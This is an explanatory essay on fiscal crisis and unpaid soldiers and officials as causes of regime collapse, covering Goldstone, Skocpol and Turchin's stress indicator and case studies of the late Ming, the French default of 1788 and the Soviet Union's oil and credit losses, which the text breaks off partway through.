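# State bankruptcy and unpaid soldiers and officials as a cause of regime collapse

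## How a government that cannot pay loses its soldiers and officials

State bankruptcy is among the oldest explanations for the fall of governments. Rulers rely on paid soldiers and officials to collect taxes, guard palaces and arrest opponents. If the money runs out, these people may stop obeying, and a ruler whom nobody obeys has lost power. People have used versions of this explanation for the fall of the French monarchy in 1792, the Soviet Union, Mobutu's regime in Zaire, the Afghan government in 1992 and the Syrian government in 2024. But some governments have left their soldiers unpaid and stayed in office. The explanation also depends on the enforcers being human. Machines that patrol, watch or shoot need no wages, though somebody has to pay for their power, parts and repair.

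A government is in *fiscal crisis* when its income and borrowing no longer cover the payments it must make. *Regime collapse* means that a ruler and the governing group lose power; a change of minister or policy does not count. Several steps lead from fiscal crisis to regime collapse, and a government can stop at any of them.

### From the treasury to the barracks

Governments run short of money when their income falls or their costs rise, and in the large farming states of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries the main cause was rising costs. The sociologist Jack Goldstone compared Stuart England, the Ottoman Empire and Ming China in *East and West in the Seventeenth Century* (1988). All three taxed land at valuations that hardly changed, while grain prices rose by roughly 500 percent between 1500 and 1650. Armies were the largest expense, and the cost of feeding and paying them rose with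 other prices.

A government that spends more than it earns can borrow if it has good credit or sell property if it has any, so it faces a fiscal crisis only when it can do neither. Stuart England exhausted both options. The Crown owned at least a quarter of England's land in the 1530s but only 5 to 10 percent by 1600. By 1615 foreign lenders were beginning to refuse it credit. The City of London kept lending against the customs duties, but within five years it wanted Crown land as security instead. By the late 1630s the Crown had pledged half its ordinary revenue to its creditors, so when Scotland rebelled in 1637, Charles I had no way to pay for a war.

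Once lenders refuse to lend, the people who run the treasury must decide who goes unpaid. Creditors, contractors, pensioners, clerks and soldiers all have a claim. An unpaid lender can refuse the next loan, but unpaid soldiers are armed and can attack the ruler. Rulers would therefore be expected to pay their soldiers first, so the interesting cases are those where they did not or could not.

Unpaid soldiers can respond in several ways, some far more dangerous to the ruler than others. They can desert, which gradually empties the garrisons. They can *mutiny*, or disobey together to get better terms, without necessarily wanting to rule. The janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's salaried infantry, mutinied repeatedly from the 1580s. Soldiers can also sell their services to someone else. The Ottomans hired landless peasants as musketeers for single campaigns, and between campaigns many of these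 men served provincial governors or became bandits. Soldiers can stand aside while others attack. Or they can launch a *coup*, an unlawful attempt by soldiers or officials to remove the ruler. Back pay may well end a mutiny but is much less likely to end a coup.

Officials matter because they bring in the money. Goldstone describes how prices rose in the late Ming provinces while revenues stood still, and local administrators fell back on personal influence and corruption. A government that spends less on its tax collectors may collect less revenue the next year, and then it has less money when it must again choose what to cut.

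A bankrupt ruler can still survive if elites decide that they need the government more than they resent it. In *State Crisis Theory*, a comparison of five research traditions, Hartley (2024) identifies four ways societies respond to a state crisis. Reform resolves the crisis fairly peacefully; in entrenchment, elites shore up the state and resist change; breakdown brings long and violent conflict; and collapse goes as far as depopulation and the loss of state functions.

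### Default, arrears and shrinking pay

Popular accounts of state bankruptcy tend to confuse three things that affect soldiers very differently. *Default* is failure to pay lenders on the agreed terms, whether or not soldiers and officials are still paid. *Arrears* are wages or debts that the government has not paid when due. *Real pay* is what a wage can buy, and inflation can cut it by half even when the government pays on time every month.

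A government can default on its other obligations and still pay its soldiers. Suppose it has 60 in cash, takes in 20 a month and owes 50 a month, of which 15 is troop pay. If it pays everyone, it loses 30 a month and the treasury is empty in two months. If it pays only the troops, it saves 5 a month and can keep paying them as long as its income holds.

The result depends heavily on that condition. Suppose that the other 35 consists of 20 for lenders and 15 for officials. If the government defaults only on the lenders, it still has to pay 30 a month from an income of 20, and its cash lasts six months. To make the cash last longer, it must also stop paying officials, including those who collect the 20. If they go home and income drops to 10, the government loses 5 a month even when it pays only the troops, and the treasury is empty after a year. How much time a default gains therefore depends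 on who else the government can stop paying without doing itself serious harm.

If prices double while tax income stays at 20, roughly the problem Goldstone describes, troop pay of 15 buys half of what it did. The government owes no arrears, but the soldiers have lost as much as if it had skipped their pay every second month. To restore their real pay, it would have to find 30 a month, more than its entire income. The janissaries revolted under similar conditions. They received their pay, but prices had risen faster than it had, and the coins contained less silver than before. A modern government can print its own money, so it need never fall behind on the face value of wages. But it cannot print *hard currency*, the foreign money that sellers abroad accept, which it needs for imported fuel, food and ammunition.

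A government can also default and fall without any sign that its soldiers went unpaid. Sri Lanka suspended payments on its foreign debt on 12 April 2022, the first default in its history. The protests that had begun in March ended with a crowd storming the president's residence and the president fleeing abroad. *Fiscal Capacity and Revolutionary Destabilization* (Guseinov, Ustyuzhanin and Korotayev, 2026) reports that the heads of the security forces did nothing to prevent this. The hardships it lists are long power cuts and shortages of basic goods, and it mentions no arrears in army pay. Soldiers who stand aside may have a grievance about pay, or they may expect the protesters to win.

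### Skocpol, Goldstone and Collins

Most modern thinking about money and revolution goes back to Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), a comparison of France, Russia and China. In her account, pressure from rival states with stronger armies leads a monarchy to try to extract more from its society, which brings it into conflict with its own upper classes. In a passage quoted by the blog Esoteric Revue (2020), she argued that prosperous landed classes in France and late imperial China had gained leverage inside the royal administration as well as against it, so they could block the crown from within. Defeats in the Seven Years' War and the Sino-Japanese War, for example, made reform urgent when these classes were best placed to stop it.

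In Skocpol's account, war and foreign competition drain the treasury, and peasant revolt follows once the state can no longer repress it. She did not offer this as a general law. According to the reading notes *Skocpol States and Social Revolutions*, her reasons were that the countries she studied had particular histories, and that military technology and the bases of state power change over time.

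Goldstone, a student of Skocpol's, believed that revolutions came in waves because of population growth. It raised food prices and lowered wages, and at the same time it produced bigger armies, which cost more, and more sons of good families competing for a limited number of offices. He also thought the fortunes of peasants and workers rose and fell, whereas Skocpol's account treats them as always having grievances and only waiting for an opening. He recalls in *Demographic Structural Theory* (2017), a memoir of the idea, that Skocpol told him nobody would care about his proposed thesis even if he succeeded.

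He put his three ingredients (fiscal distress, competition among elites, and the potential for mass mobilization) into a single number, the political stress indicator. The version in common use today comes from Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, who kept Goldstone's logic and changed the formulas:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

- **MMP**, mass mobilization potential, is (1/w) × (urban share of the population) × (share of the population aged 20 to 29). Here w is the typical wage divided by GDP per head, so MMP rises as workers fall behind.
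- **EMP**, elite mobilization potential, is (1/ε) × E/(sN). Here ε is average elite income divided by GDP per head, E is the number of elites, N is the population and s is the number of government employees per inhabitant. The second fraction is therefore elites per government job.
- **SFD**, state fiscal distress, is (Y/G) × D: government debt as a share of GDP, times a measure of how far people distrust the state.

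Turchin multiplies the three terms, so stress is near zero if any one of them is. A bankrupt government with contented elites and well-fed towns therefore scores low, whereas if he had added the terms, a large enough debt could produce a crisis by itself. When all three double, stress rises eightfold; when fiscal distress triples and elite competition falls to a third, stress stays the same. The equation also gives the terms equal weight, since doubling any one of them has the same effect. No experiment or deeper principle dictates that choice. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), who adopt Turchin's approach in *Political Stress*, call such an equation a good starting place for a phenomenon that still lacks a fundamental theory.

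A more serious problem for studying unpaid soldiers is that the formula does not include them. It uses debt and distrust as proxies, and debt is a poor one. A rich government can owe more than a year's GDP and still pay its army on time, while a government that nobody will lend to may have very little debt and troops who have not been paid for months. The indicator measures pressure on a society, but not whether that pressure has affected the army.

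Goldstone reports that his original indicator for England was low and stable before the seventeenth century, peaked in 1640–1660 and then declined. That fits the English Revolution well, but the peak includes the revolution itself, which may have caused some of the stress. Sociologists gave his 1991 book their association's main award, but historians mostly rejected it. Lawrence Stone, a leading historian of the English Revolution, attacked its approach to history as wrong-headed and far too broad.

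The sociologist Randall Collins simplified Goldstone's theory of state breakdown, which had included widespread violence in its definition. According to *Mechanisms of State Disintegration* (Shevsky 2022), Collins replaced violence with mass mobilization and kept three conditions: fiscal crisis, deadlock among elites, and mobilization from below. He also described a loop in which military overstretch drains resources, elites fight over what remains, and their fight worsens the fiscal crisis. In a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, he says that the popular movement comes last, because it matters only after fiscal crisis and elite deadlock have weakened enforcement, and that its slogans may have nothing to do with why the money ran out.

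Regimes can also fall without running out of money to pay their soldiers and officials. In *Why revolutions succeed or fail (what sociologists say)*, published by History News Network, Collins contrasts state breakdown with "tipping point" revolutions, in which a crowd grows until the authorities lose their nerve. In Paris in February 1848, the government called out 30,000 troops against a banned banquet. Most of them stood about unsure what to do, and within three days the king had fled. That June, with the mood reversed, the army kept its discipline and helped to crush a second rising. Collins mentions no change in the soldiers' pay between February and June. Their expectations of what everyone else would do had changed, and this was apparently enough to change how they acted.

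Until recently, few researchers had tested the fiscal part of these theories across many countries. Guseinov and colleagues did so with data from 1950 to 2024, which include 105 armed and 222 unarmed revolutions. They measured government debt as a share of GDP and allowed its effect to vary with a country's income. In poor countries, the yearly chance of an armed revolution rises from 0.09 percent at the lowest levels of debt to 6.8 percent at the highest. In rich countries, the chance falls slightly as debt grows. They found no clear effect on unarmed revolutions in either group.

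This is decent support for a link between fiscal trouble and armed revolt in poor states, but fairly weak support for the idea that unpaid soldiers are what connects them. The researchers suggest that indebted poor governments can no longer fund their armies and keep elites loyal, but their data cover debts and not payrolls. The 6.8 percent figure also applies to the far end of the debt scale. The choice of measure matters too. They cite a 2010 study by Thies that used revenue as a share of GDP and found no significant effect on the outbreak of civil wars.

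### The fall of the Ming

Goldstone traces each step of this process in China under the Ming dynasty, which lost Beijing in 1644. The founding emperor had the land-tax quota carved on stone tablets in 1385. Land tax supplied about two thirds of imperial revenue, but the quota stayed the same while the population grew from about 65 million to 150 million by the late sixteenth century. Local gentry resubmitted old registers as if they were new. Influential families found it easiest to avoid paying in the lower Yangtze, the richest region.

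Shortages affected the Ming army early. Its soldiers came from hereditary military families, who were supposed to farm when they were not fighting and receive extra support from their districts. As districts ran short, the authorities suspended rations and salaries. So many soldiers left that by the sixteenth century units often had only a tenth of their prescribed strength.

The dynasty did not fall then. It hired other men, mostly for the northern frontier, and had to pay them in silver. The army's yearly cost rose from under 500,000 taels in the late fifteenth century to nearly 4 million in the early seventeenth (a tael was about 1.3 ounces of silver). A soldier's basic annual pay rose from 6 taels in the 1550s to 18. This tripling of pay explains only part of the eightfold rise in cost. Much of the rest presumably came from replacing men who were meant to feed themselves with men on wages.

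These figures for cost and desertion do not show how many months' pay the treasury owed. Goldstone cites an estimate of 45 million ounces of silver for the government's annual tax revenue in the late sixteenth century. That is several times the army's cost of 4 million taels, or a little over 5 million ounces. Much of the revenue must have been committed elsewhere or never have reached the officials who paid the troops, which is consistent with his view that the Ming state taxed too little and too unfairly.

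The Ming government ran deficits every year from the 1590s. A reserve that the minister Zhang Juzheng had built up in 1572–82 covered them until wars with Japan and the Manchus used it up. Surcharges then doubled or tripled the nominal local tax burden, though Goldstone doubts that collectors ever brought in the full amounts. Unpaid mercenaries who had turned to banditry started the risings, and deserters from the northern armies formed the core of the rebel forces. To save money, the court also stopped paying the mounted attendants of the postal service and later dismissed them. They joined the rebels and made good cavalry. By the 1640s the government had lost several provinces and its treasury was empty. Li Zicheng's rebel armies began the dynasty's destruction, part of the gentry changed sides, and the Manchus completed the conquest.

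Other historians, including Pierre Chaunu and William Atwell, emphasize silver instead. They argue that China depended on imported bullion and that its economy stalled when shipments fell. Goldstone replies that the imports were small relative to the economy. Trade with Europe brought in 2 or 3 million ounces in a normal year, in an economy worth perhaps 825 million to 1.1 billion ounces, and Japan sent more than Europe did. He also points out that silver lost value against copper, gold and rice in the 1630s and 1640s, when a shortage should have made it more valuable. This price evidence is his best argument. The comparison with the whole economy is less persuasive, because taxes and army pay depended on silver in a way that most of village life probably did not, and he concedes that nobody knows how much silver was in circulation. He also accepts that imports fell in the late 1630s and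 early 1640s. The rebellions were well under way by then, so the drop may have made things worse but can hardly have started them.

Drought is a stronger rival explanation. The drought of 1628 drove hungry peasants into the rebel armies, and without them the deserters might have remained a policing problem. Factional conflict also weakened the court, which purged 700 sympathizers of one reform movement in the 1620s and went through fifty grand secretaries, the equivalent of prime ministers, between 1628 and 1644. Such a government would have struggled to repair its finances even with good harvests. Goldstone objects to the Marxist view that the growth of capitalism lay behind the whole century's upheavals, arguing that the same crisis struck Istanbul and Beijing as hard as London.

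### Four questions for any collapse

The Ming case shows that an accurate account of an empty treasury can easily seem to prove more than it does about why a regime collapsed. Four questions help to test such an explanation.

1. **Who went unpaid?** Foreign lenders, village clerks, frontier conscripts and palace guards are not interchangeable. Under the Ming the list included hereditary garrisons, hired frontier troops and postal riders, so the shortage clearly reached armed men.

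2. **For how long?** Men who wait a month for their wages grumble; men who wait a year have found another way to eat. The question covers real pay as well as arrears. For the Ming the answer is loose: the trouble lasted for generations, but no count of months attaches to the units that rebelled.

3. **Did the ruler lose control afterwards?** The order matters because causation can run backwards. Rebels who hold a province also hold its taxes, so part of the emptiness of the Ming treasury in the 1640s was a result of the revolt. The suspended salaries and the dismissals came earlier, however, and that favours the fiscal story. The long survival of the dynasty after its hereditary army had melted away counts against any quick or mechanical version of it.

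4. **What else was happening?** War, famine, a split elite or a foreign army may have been enough without the arrears. In China all of them were present. With its soldiers paid, the Ming court would still have had the Manchus at the frontier and the drought in the northwest, but probably not its own deserters at the core of the rebellion.

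## France, 1786–1792: default and the fall of the monarchy

In August 1788 the French crown announced that it would stop paying many of its creditors fully in cash. Eleven months later it lost control of Paris, and in September 1792 France became a republic. The crown was in default, but whether its soldiers went unpaid is a separate question, which the text of the decree suspending payments largely answers.

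### How the crown borrowed

The crown raised much of its long-term money by selling annuities. The buyer of a *perpetual annuity* handed over a sum and received interest every year, with no date by which the crown had to return the capital. A *life annuity* paid a higher rate but ended when a named person died. The crown needed such loans mainly for wars. Between 1777 and 1783, while France helped the American colonies against Britain, it took on about 733 million livres of new debt. (A building labourer in Paris earned roughly 1.4 livres for a summer day's work.)

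Jacques Necker, the Genevan banker who ran the royal finances for the first half of that war, sold many life annuities, which paid out for as long as a person named in the contract lived. Most life annuities paid 8 to 10 percent a year, according to *Tontines, Public Finance, and Revolution in France and England, 1688–1789* (Weir, 1989). The crown often offered the same rate whatever the named person's age, so bankers in Geneva named healthy young girls. An investor who put 1,000 livres into a 10 percent annuity on a girl of seven would collect 5,300 livres if she lived to sixty.

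Ministers raised short-term money by drawing bills on the financiers who collected the taxes. Each bill promised payment out of future revenue, and bankers bought it at a discount. In *The French public debt in the nineteenth century*, Velde (2024) describes how these bills usually piled up until the crown could no longer manage them and forced the holders to take long-term debt instead, as it did in 1759, 1770 and 1788. Once the treasury had sold next year's taxes, it also had to borrow again to get through that year. In *Retour sur les origines financières de la Révolution française*, an exchange between three specialists (Legay, Félix and White, 2009), Marie-Laure Legay argues that the state eventually lost effective control of its own income this way.

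Britain borrowed more cheaply. Its main security was the consol, a perpetual annuity with a standard 3 percent coupon. *Historical Reflections on Interest Rates and the Emergence of the Yield Curve* (2026) credits standardisation and open public accounts with creating an active market where holders could resell their debt. French annuities came in many forms, including some that lasted for as many as four lives. Consols yielded 4.64 percent on average in the 1780s, while French long-term debt yielded more than 9 percent as the crisis approached, according to White (1989), in *Was There a Solution to the Ancien Régime's Financial Dilemma?*

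Lenders had good reason to charge the French crown more, because it had defaulted on them before. In the model in *Optimal Taxation with Endogenous Default under Incomplete Markets* (2015), the mere risk of default limits how much a government can borrow, and France in the century before 1789 is one of the paper's historical examples. Lenders also had little idea of the state of the crown's finances, because French ministers published no regular accounts, whereas the British Parliament saw the accounts every year and voted the taxes to service the debt. White points out that Parisian notaries, who acted as investment advisers, steered most of their clients towards annuities from private borrowers because these seemed safer. The crown sometimes borrowed through the Estates of Burgundy, a provincial assembly with a better reputation for repayment, and gave up some of the province's taxes to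 cover the interest. This raised money but made the privileges of such bodies harder to abolish.

By 1788 the French debt stood at 56 percent of GDP and the British debt at 182 percent. Yearly payments came to 7.5 percent of the debt in France and 3.8 percent in Britain. Tax revenue was 7 percent of GDP in France and 12 percent in Britain. By these figures, debt payments took about 60 percent of tax revenue in France and about 58 percent in Britain, yet only France defaulted.

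The 7.5 percent includes repayment of capital. Of the 292.2 million livres in French debt service, Weir counts 65.8 million for redeeming loans, mostly short-term ones from the American war. Life annuities also returned part of the buyer's capital with each payment. He puts total repayment at 30 percent or more of debt service, so interest alone cost at most about 5.3 percent of the debt. French borrowing was therefore not quite as ruinous as the headline comparison suggests. But a government that must repay large loans every year has to find new lenders every year, as the Soviet Union also had to in the 1980s. Britain's debt was mostly perpetual, so it could get through a bad year in the credit market much more easily.

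### From Calonne to the Estates-General

In August 1786 Charles-Alexandre de Calonne, the finance minister, told Louis XVI that the crown could not keep covering its deficit with loans. He proposed a land tax that nobles and clergy would also pay, new provincial assemblies, and an end to internal customs duties. Tax edicts normally went to the *parlements*, high courts that registered royal laws and could delay them. Calonne expected the *parlements* to resist, so he took his plan instead to an Assembly of Notables, a body of nobles, bishops, magistrates and mayors chosen by the king. The assembly opened in February 1787.

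The Notables accepted the provincial assemblies and opposed the land tax, much as Skocpol's account of elites inside the royal administration would predict. Calonne had also damaged his own case by assuring everyone for years that the finances were sound. Félix thinks that his sudden disclosure of the deficit harmed the government's reputation for good faith. Investors seem to have been surprised too. White finds no sign of alarm in the price of French debt until the disclosures of 1787, although the finances had been getting worse for years. Calonne bypassed the Notables and appealed to the public, the court joined his enemies, and Louis dismissed him in April.

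His successor, Archbishop Loménie de Brienne, had been one of his critics but soon needed much the same tax. The Parlement of Paris replied that only the Estates-General could approve it. This assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners had last met in 1614. On 6 August 1787 the king had the land tax and a stamp duty registered in his own presence, and the next day the magistrates declared the registration null and illegal. The royal council, the Conseil d'État, overturned their ruling on 2 September. By then Louis had exiled the magistrates to Troyes, where they held out at first but grew bored. In a compromise that autumn, the parlement prolonged some older taxes and Brienne dropped the new ones.

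Brienne then fell back on borrowing. On 19 November the king asked the parlement to register a series of loans running to 1792, and promised to call the Estates-General in 1792. A majority seemed willing, but the Duke of Orléans protested, others began to waver, and Louis simply ordered the registration. The loans still needed willing investors.

In May 1788 Brienne tried to bypass the parlements by giving a new plenary court the power to register laws. The magistrates resisted, and in June a crowd in Grenoble threw roof tiles at the troops sent to enforce the king's orders. The Parlement of Flanders later declared that its members would rather have buried themselves under the ruins of the laws than help to overthrow them. On 8 August Brienne suspended the plenary court and set the Estates-General to meet on 1 May 1789.

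The default came eight days after this concession and so cannot have caused it. Brienne gave way because he could neither sell new loans nor get new taxes registered, problems he faced well before the treasury suspended any payments.

### Who went unpaid in August 1788

The decree of 16 August survives in full in the *Recueil des Édits, Arrêts, Lettres-Patentes, Déclarations, Règlemens et Ordonnances*, a collection printed in Lille in 1788. In the preamble, the king complained that people who should have supported public confidence had undermined it, and that any new loan would probably fail. Until the end of 1789, the treasury would therefore make some payments partly in treasury bills. These bore 5 percent interest, and holders could put them towards a future royal loan. The main rules were as follows.

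| Payment | In cash | In treasury bills |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of soldiers and sailors | All | None |
| Salaries up to 1,200 livres | All | None |
| Salaries from 1,200 to 3,000 livres | Five eighths, and at least 1,200 livres | The rest |
| Salaries above 3,000 livres | Three fifths, and at least 1,875 livres | The rest |
| Annuities up to 500 livres | All | None |
| Annuities from 500 to 1,200 livres | Five eighths, and at least 500 livres | The rest |
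| Annuities above 1,200 livres | Three fifths, and at least 750 livres | The rest |
| Most other spending by ministries | Three fifths | Two fifths |
| Gifts and bonuses | None | All |

A clerk on 1,500 livres would have received 1,200 in cash and 300 in bills, and a senior official on 10,000 livres would have received 4,000 in bills. The crown also postponed most repayments of capital for a year but kept paying interest. It exempted the loans of provincial estates and some foreign loans, presumably because it hoped to borrow from these lenders again.

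The decree thus exempted soldiers' pay, and its preamble lists the army first among the exemptions. It also protected small annuitants and junior clerks, the people least able to wait. The army's protection had two gaps. The exemption covers *solde*, the pay of the troops. Officers generally drew *appointements*, the decree's word for salaries, so a well-paid officer may have had to take some bills. Contractors who fed and clothed the army probably came under the rule for ministries. Neither gap would have left a private soldier without his wages.

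The scheme also lasted only 29 days. Payments that included bills were due to start only in September, when the clerks would have the bills ready, so few people can have received any. But the scheme caused alarm in France and abroad. Brienne resigned on 25 August. HiSCoD, a database of historical conflicts, records that noisy crowds in Paris burned his effigy when they heard the news and gathered again on the 27th.

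The king brought back Necker, whom lenders trusted. On 14 September a new decree ordered the treasury to pay everything in cash as before. According to the decree, the treasury would still have to delay the least urgent payments a little and find some credit to last until the Estates-General met. So it probably owed some arrears that autumn to people who Necker thought could wait. On 23 September the king restored the parlements and brought the Estates-General forward to January, although it did not open until May.

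This default was mild, yet it did far more damage than the one in 1770, when the finance minister Terray repudiated part of the debt outright and the monarchy carried on. The difference seems to be who the creditors were. In earlier defaults the crown could put much of the loss on a small group of unpopular financiers, and until 1716 it even put them on trial. White argues that selective default became politically harder as the crown sold annuities to a wider public. Weir adds that the repudiation of 1770 helped shape the political attitudes of life annuitants, who were the most important class of creditors by the late 1780s. They had good reason to want some control over the next finance minister. Félix agrees that a repudiation like Terray's had become unthinkable by 1787, but says that historians have not yet properly explained why.

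### Was the crisis avoidable?

In a 1989 article, the economic historian Eugene White argues that historians have underrated the reforms of the monarchy's last two decades. Persistent peacetime deficits, the usual explanation for the monarchy's fall, did not appear until the mid-1780s, when what he calls reactionary finance ministers abandoned the earlier policies. White thinks a severe crisis in 1788 or 1789 would have been unlikely if they had kept to those policies.

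British experience lends this some support. After the American war, William Pitt's government raised its revenue by 35 percent without a revolution, largely by adjusting taxes on consumer goods and cracking down on fraud. Félix notes that France needed roughly the same increase in 1787 to balance its budget.

The timing of the deficits supports White's argument less than it seems to. Necker had paid for the war by borrowing, and loans had reached 468 million livres when he left office in 1781. He meant to cover the interest with savings elsewhere in the budget. His successors had to pay that interest and, later, redeem the short-term loans. Part of the deficit of the mid-1780s was therefore a delayed cost of the war, which even a careful minister would have faced. White can still reply that such a minister would have handled it better.

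Some historians blame the tax system. France was richer in total than Britain but collected a much smaller share of its income in tax. People in the most prosperous northern districts paid about 30 livres a head, close to the British average, while those in the centre and in privileged provinces paid less than 20. To even out the burden, the crown would have had to cut exemptions it had granted or sold. Gail Bossenga, whom Legay cites, says the monarchy fell because it collected too little tax. The exemptions explain why revenue was hard to raise, but they were too old to explain why the crisis came in 1788.

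Others blame politics but disagree about who was at fault. Michel Morineau thinks the supposedly absolute government lacked the will to stand up to a small group of privileged complainers. Bossenga and Munro Price stress that the king wanted to govern without consulting his elites. Legay thinks the main obstacle was the crown's refusal to open its accounts, because taxpayers would not agree to pay more until they saw where the money went. In 1764, for example, the crown denied the courts access to the tax collectors' registers.

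By 2009 White himself had moved close to this view. He argued that the crown could have had more revenue if it had given up some control over spending, and that by 1788 it was too late to turn back. He thought investors wanted the Estates-General because a king who escaped his debts without new oversight might borrow recklessly again. *The French Revolution and the Politics of Government Finance, 1770–1815* (White 1995) attributes the revolutionaries' own trouble with the deficit to a war of attrition between economic interests that each tried to shift the cost onto others.

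White argues convincingly that the sums needed were within reach, but his counterfactual is less convincing politically, because the policies he admires depended on ministers the king could dismiss at any moment. Louis had dismissed Turgot in 1776 and let Necker go in the middle of a war, so a lender in 1785 could hardly count on 20 years of good management.

### Why the army failed the king

The Estates-General opened on 5 May 1789, and in June the commoners' deputies declared themselves a National Assembly. Louis brought regiments up to Paris and on 11 July dismissed Necker again. Three days later a crowd took the Bastille, a royal fortress in eastern Paris, helped by several dozen soldiers of the French Guards, who brought cannon.

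The French Guards were the main royal regiment stationed in Paris, about 3,600 strong. In April 1789 they fired on rioters at the Réveillon wallpaper works and killed dozens of people. By the end of June whole companies were refusing to act against crowds. There is no sign that their pay had stopped in those two months. The political situation had changed, and these soldiers were unusually exposed to it because many had wives in the city and worked at civilian trades when off duty. They also disliked their strict new colonel and had little hope of promotion, since nobles held nearly all the higher ranks.

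Shrinking real pay may have played some part in turning the soldiers. After the poor harvest of 1788, the royal council admitted in November that the sheaves had yielded less grain than usual and that it could not promise to keep prices down. By July 1789 bread in Paris was very expensive. But soldiers had faced the same shortage in April, when they obeyed orders. The shortage probably did more to bring crowds into the streets than to turn the soldiers, although soldiers would have been more reluctant to shoot hungry neighbours.

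Louis himself blamed agitators. In the declaration he left behind when he tried to flee Paris in June 1791, he complained that he had become a prisoner and that former French Guards, now paid by the city, were guarding him. Paris had taken these men into its new National Guard after they changed sides, so the city's pay can hardly explain why they joined the Revolution, though it would have given them a reason to stay with it.

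The fiscal crisis still affected the army in other ways. War spending fell from 105.8 million livres in 1787 to 95.3 million in 1788, according to one set of accounts. To save money, the crown disbanded several mounted units of the royal household in these years, losing troops who might have been more dependable than the French Guards. These cuts also blocked the careers of noble officers and left the king with a smaller, more discontented army, though the remaining soldiers were still paid. In July 1789 his commanders doubted that even the regiments around Paris would fire on the crowd. They withdrew the regiments, and Louis recalled Necker again.

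The mutiny at Nancy in August 1790 was much more directly about money. Three regiments were stationed there, one of them Swiss. Soldiers in the King's Regiment were quarrelling by July, when grenadiers locked up some whom they accused of taking payment to provoke fights with members of the regiment's committee. The larger dispute was over regimental funds, which officers managed and which came partly from deductions from the men's pay. The soldiers believed officers had kept some of the money and demanded to see the accounts, and Swiss officers had two men flogged for asking.

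These soldiers thought they were owed money, and some of them probably were. But the treasury had already paid it out, and it had gone missing inside the regiments, so a solvent government could have faced the same complaint. The National Assembly had voted the troops a pay rise earlier in the year, and on 6 August it responded to the complaint by ordering audits of regimental accounts. It did not tolerate the mutiny, however. On 31 August the Marquis de Bouillé stormed Nancy with loyal troops and National Guards. Swiss courts martial then had more than twenty of the mutineers executed and sent 41 to the galleys. The mutiny did nothing to remove the king or the Assembly, though its repression made many soldiers distrust their officers more.

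France is therefore a strong case of lost credit forcing political concessions, but a weak case of unpaid enforcers. The crown had to ask an assembly for taxes because nobody would lend to it, and once the assembly met, the king could not control it. Velde likewise traces the National Assembly to the search for a body with the authority to accept new taxes. This explains how Louis lost his freedom to govern in 1789, but not why he lost his throne in 1792.

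By then the Assembly had taken over the lands of the Catholic Church, which were worth roughly as much as the public debt, and was paying creditors in *assignats*, paper that they could use to buy the land. This eventually cleared about half the debt. After war broke out in April 1792, the government printed far more assignats than the land could back, and they lost nearly all their value over the following years. The major default came only in 1797, when the republic defaulted on two thirds of the remaining debt.

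The monarchy fell in 1792 mostly because the king had tried to escape and failed, the war was going badly, and people suspected that he wanted the enemy to win. On 10 August, National Guards and volunteers from the provinces attacked the Tuileries palace in Paris. Louis had already taken refuge with the Assembly. His Swiss Guards defended the palace until he ordered them to stop, and about 600 of them died.

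## The Soviet Union, 1985–1991: lost oil income, foreign debt and control of the payroll

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985 and resigned as president on 25 December 1991, when there was no longer a Soviet Union to govern. Between those dates, his government lost much of its income from oil, then its credit with foreign banks, and finally the tax revenue from which it paid its army.

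Yegor Gaidar, the economist who took charge of Russia's economic policy in November 1991, thought these losses explained most of what happened. His account in *The Soviet Collapse* (2007) centers on grain and oil. He was not a neutral observer. He estimated that most Russians believed reformers had ruined a working superpower, and he wanted to show that it was bankrupt before they took over.

### Gaidar's account

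After Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms, Soviet farming never caught up with the growth of the cities. From the 1960s to the late 1980s the state bought about 65 million tons of grain a year from its farms, while the urban population grew by 80 million. Russia had been the world's biggest grain exporter before the First World War, but the Soviet Union became the biggest importer and had to pay foreign sellers in hard currency. In 1963 the government spent a third of its gold reserves on 12 million tons of imported grain.

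Few foreigners wanted Soviet machinery, so the country paid for imported food with raw materials. Geologists had found huge oil fields in western Siberia, where output rose twelvefold in the twelve years after 1970. The premier, Aleksei Kosygin, would call the head of the Siberian oil company and ask for another 3 million tons above the plan because the bread situation was awful.

On 13 September 1985 the Saudi oil minister announced that his country would stop propping up the oil price. Saudi production rose fourfold over the next six months and the price collapsed. According to Gaidar, this cost the Soviet Union about $20 billion a year, and its leaders could have adjusted in three ways:

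- **Charge the allies.** Eastern European governments paid for Soviet oil and gas with goods. Demanding hard currency would have meant giving up the empire won in 1945, and a party leader who proposed it in 1985 risked losing his job.
- **Import less food.** A cut of $20 billion would have brought back rationing at wartime levels.
- **Cut military industry.** Many cities had no other large employer, and their bosses would have fought back.

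The leaders borrowed instead of taking any of these steps. In 1989 they tried to arrange a large loan from a group of 300 banks, but only five were willing to lend, and those five offered a twentieth of what was needed. Deutsche Bank and others advised the leaders to turn to Western governments, which could attach political conditions.

Gaidar thinks Soviet troops did nothing to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 because Gorbachev needed at least $100 billion from the West and would not have got it if his army had crushed demonstrators in Warsaw. When Soviet forces tried to regain control of the Baltic republics in January 1991, the West replied that Moscow could do as it liked but would not get the money. In November 1991 the foreign trade bank wrote to the leadership that the state had no money left.

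### What the oil price fall cost

The figure of $20 billion a year is almost certainly too high for the loss of hard currency, because it exceeds the Soviet Union's total hard-currency earnings from oil. The CIA's *Soviet Oil Trade in 1982-83* (1984) put oil earnings at $14.9 billion in 1982, a record year. The CIA's *USSR: Facing the Dilemma of Hard Currency Shortages* (1986) put all hard-currency exports in 1985 at $27 billion. Oil normally brought in about 60 percent of hard-currency revenue from the West, according to *Review of the Soviet oil industry in 1985*, so it would have earned roughly $16 billion that year.

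If the price had halved and the volume had stayed the same, the loss would have been about $8 billion. Forecasts at the time were lower still. A CIA outlook for 1986 warned of a loss of up to $4–6 billion from lower prices and smaller exports. The Los Angeles Times (1986) expected a loss of several billion dollars a year, after the price had fallen from $29 a barrel to under $16 in about three months.

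Gaidar may have been counting in 2006 dollars, which bought little more than half as much as 1986 dollars, or he may have included oil sent to allies. In The Moscow Times, the historian Chris Miller (2014) puts the fall in export revenue at about 15 billion rubles, or $24 billion at the official 1989 exchange rate. Soviet ruble figures for oil exports usually included deliveries to communist countries. Losing the income from those deliveries hurt the Soviet Union, but that income had never paid for American grain.

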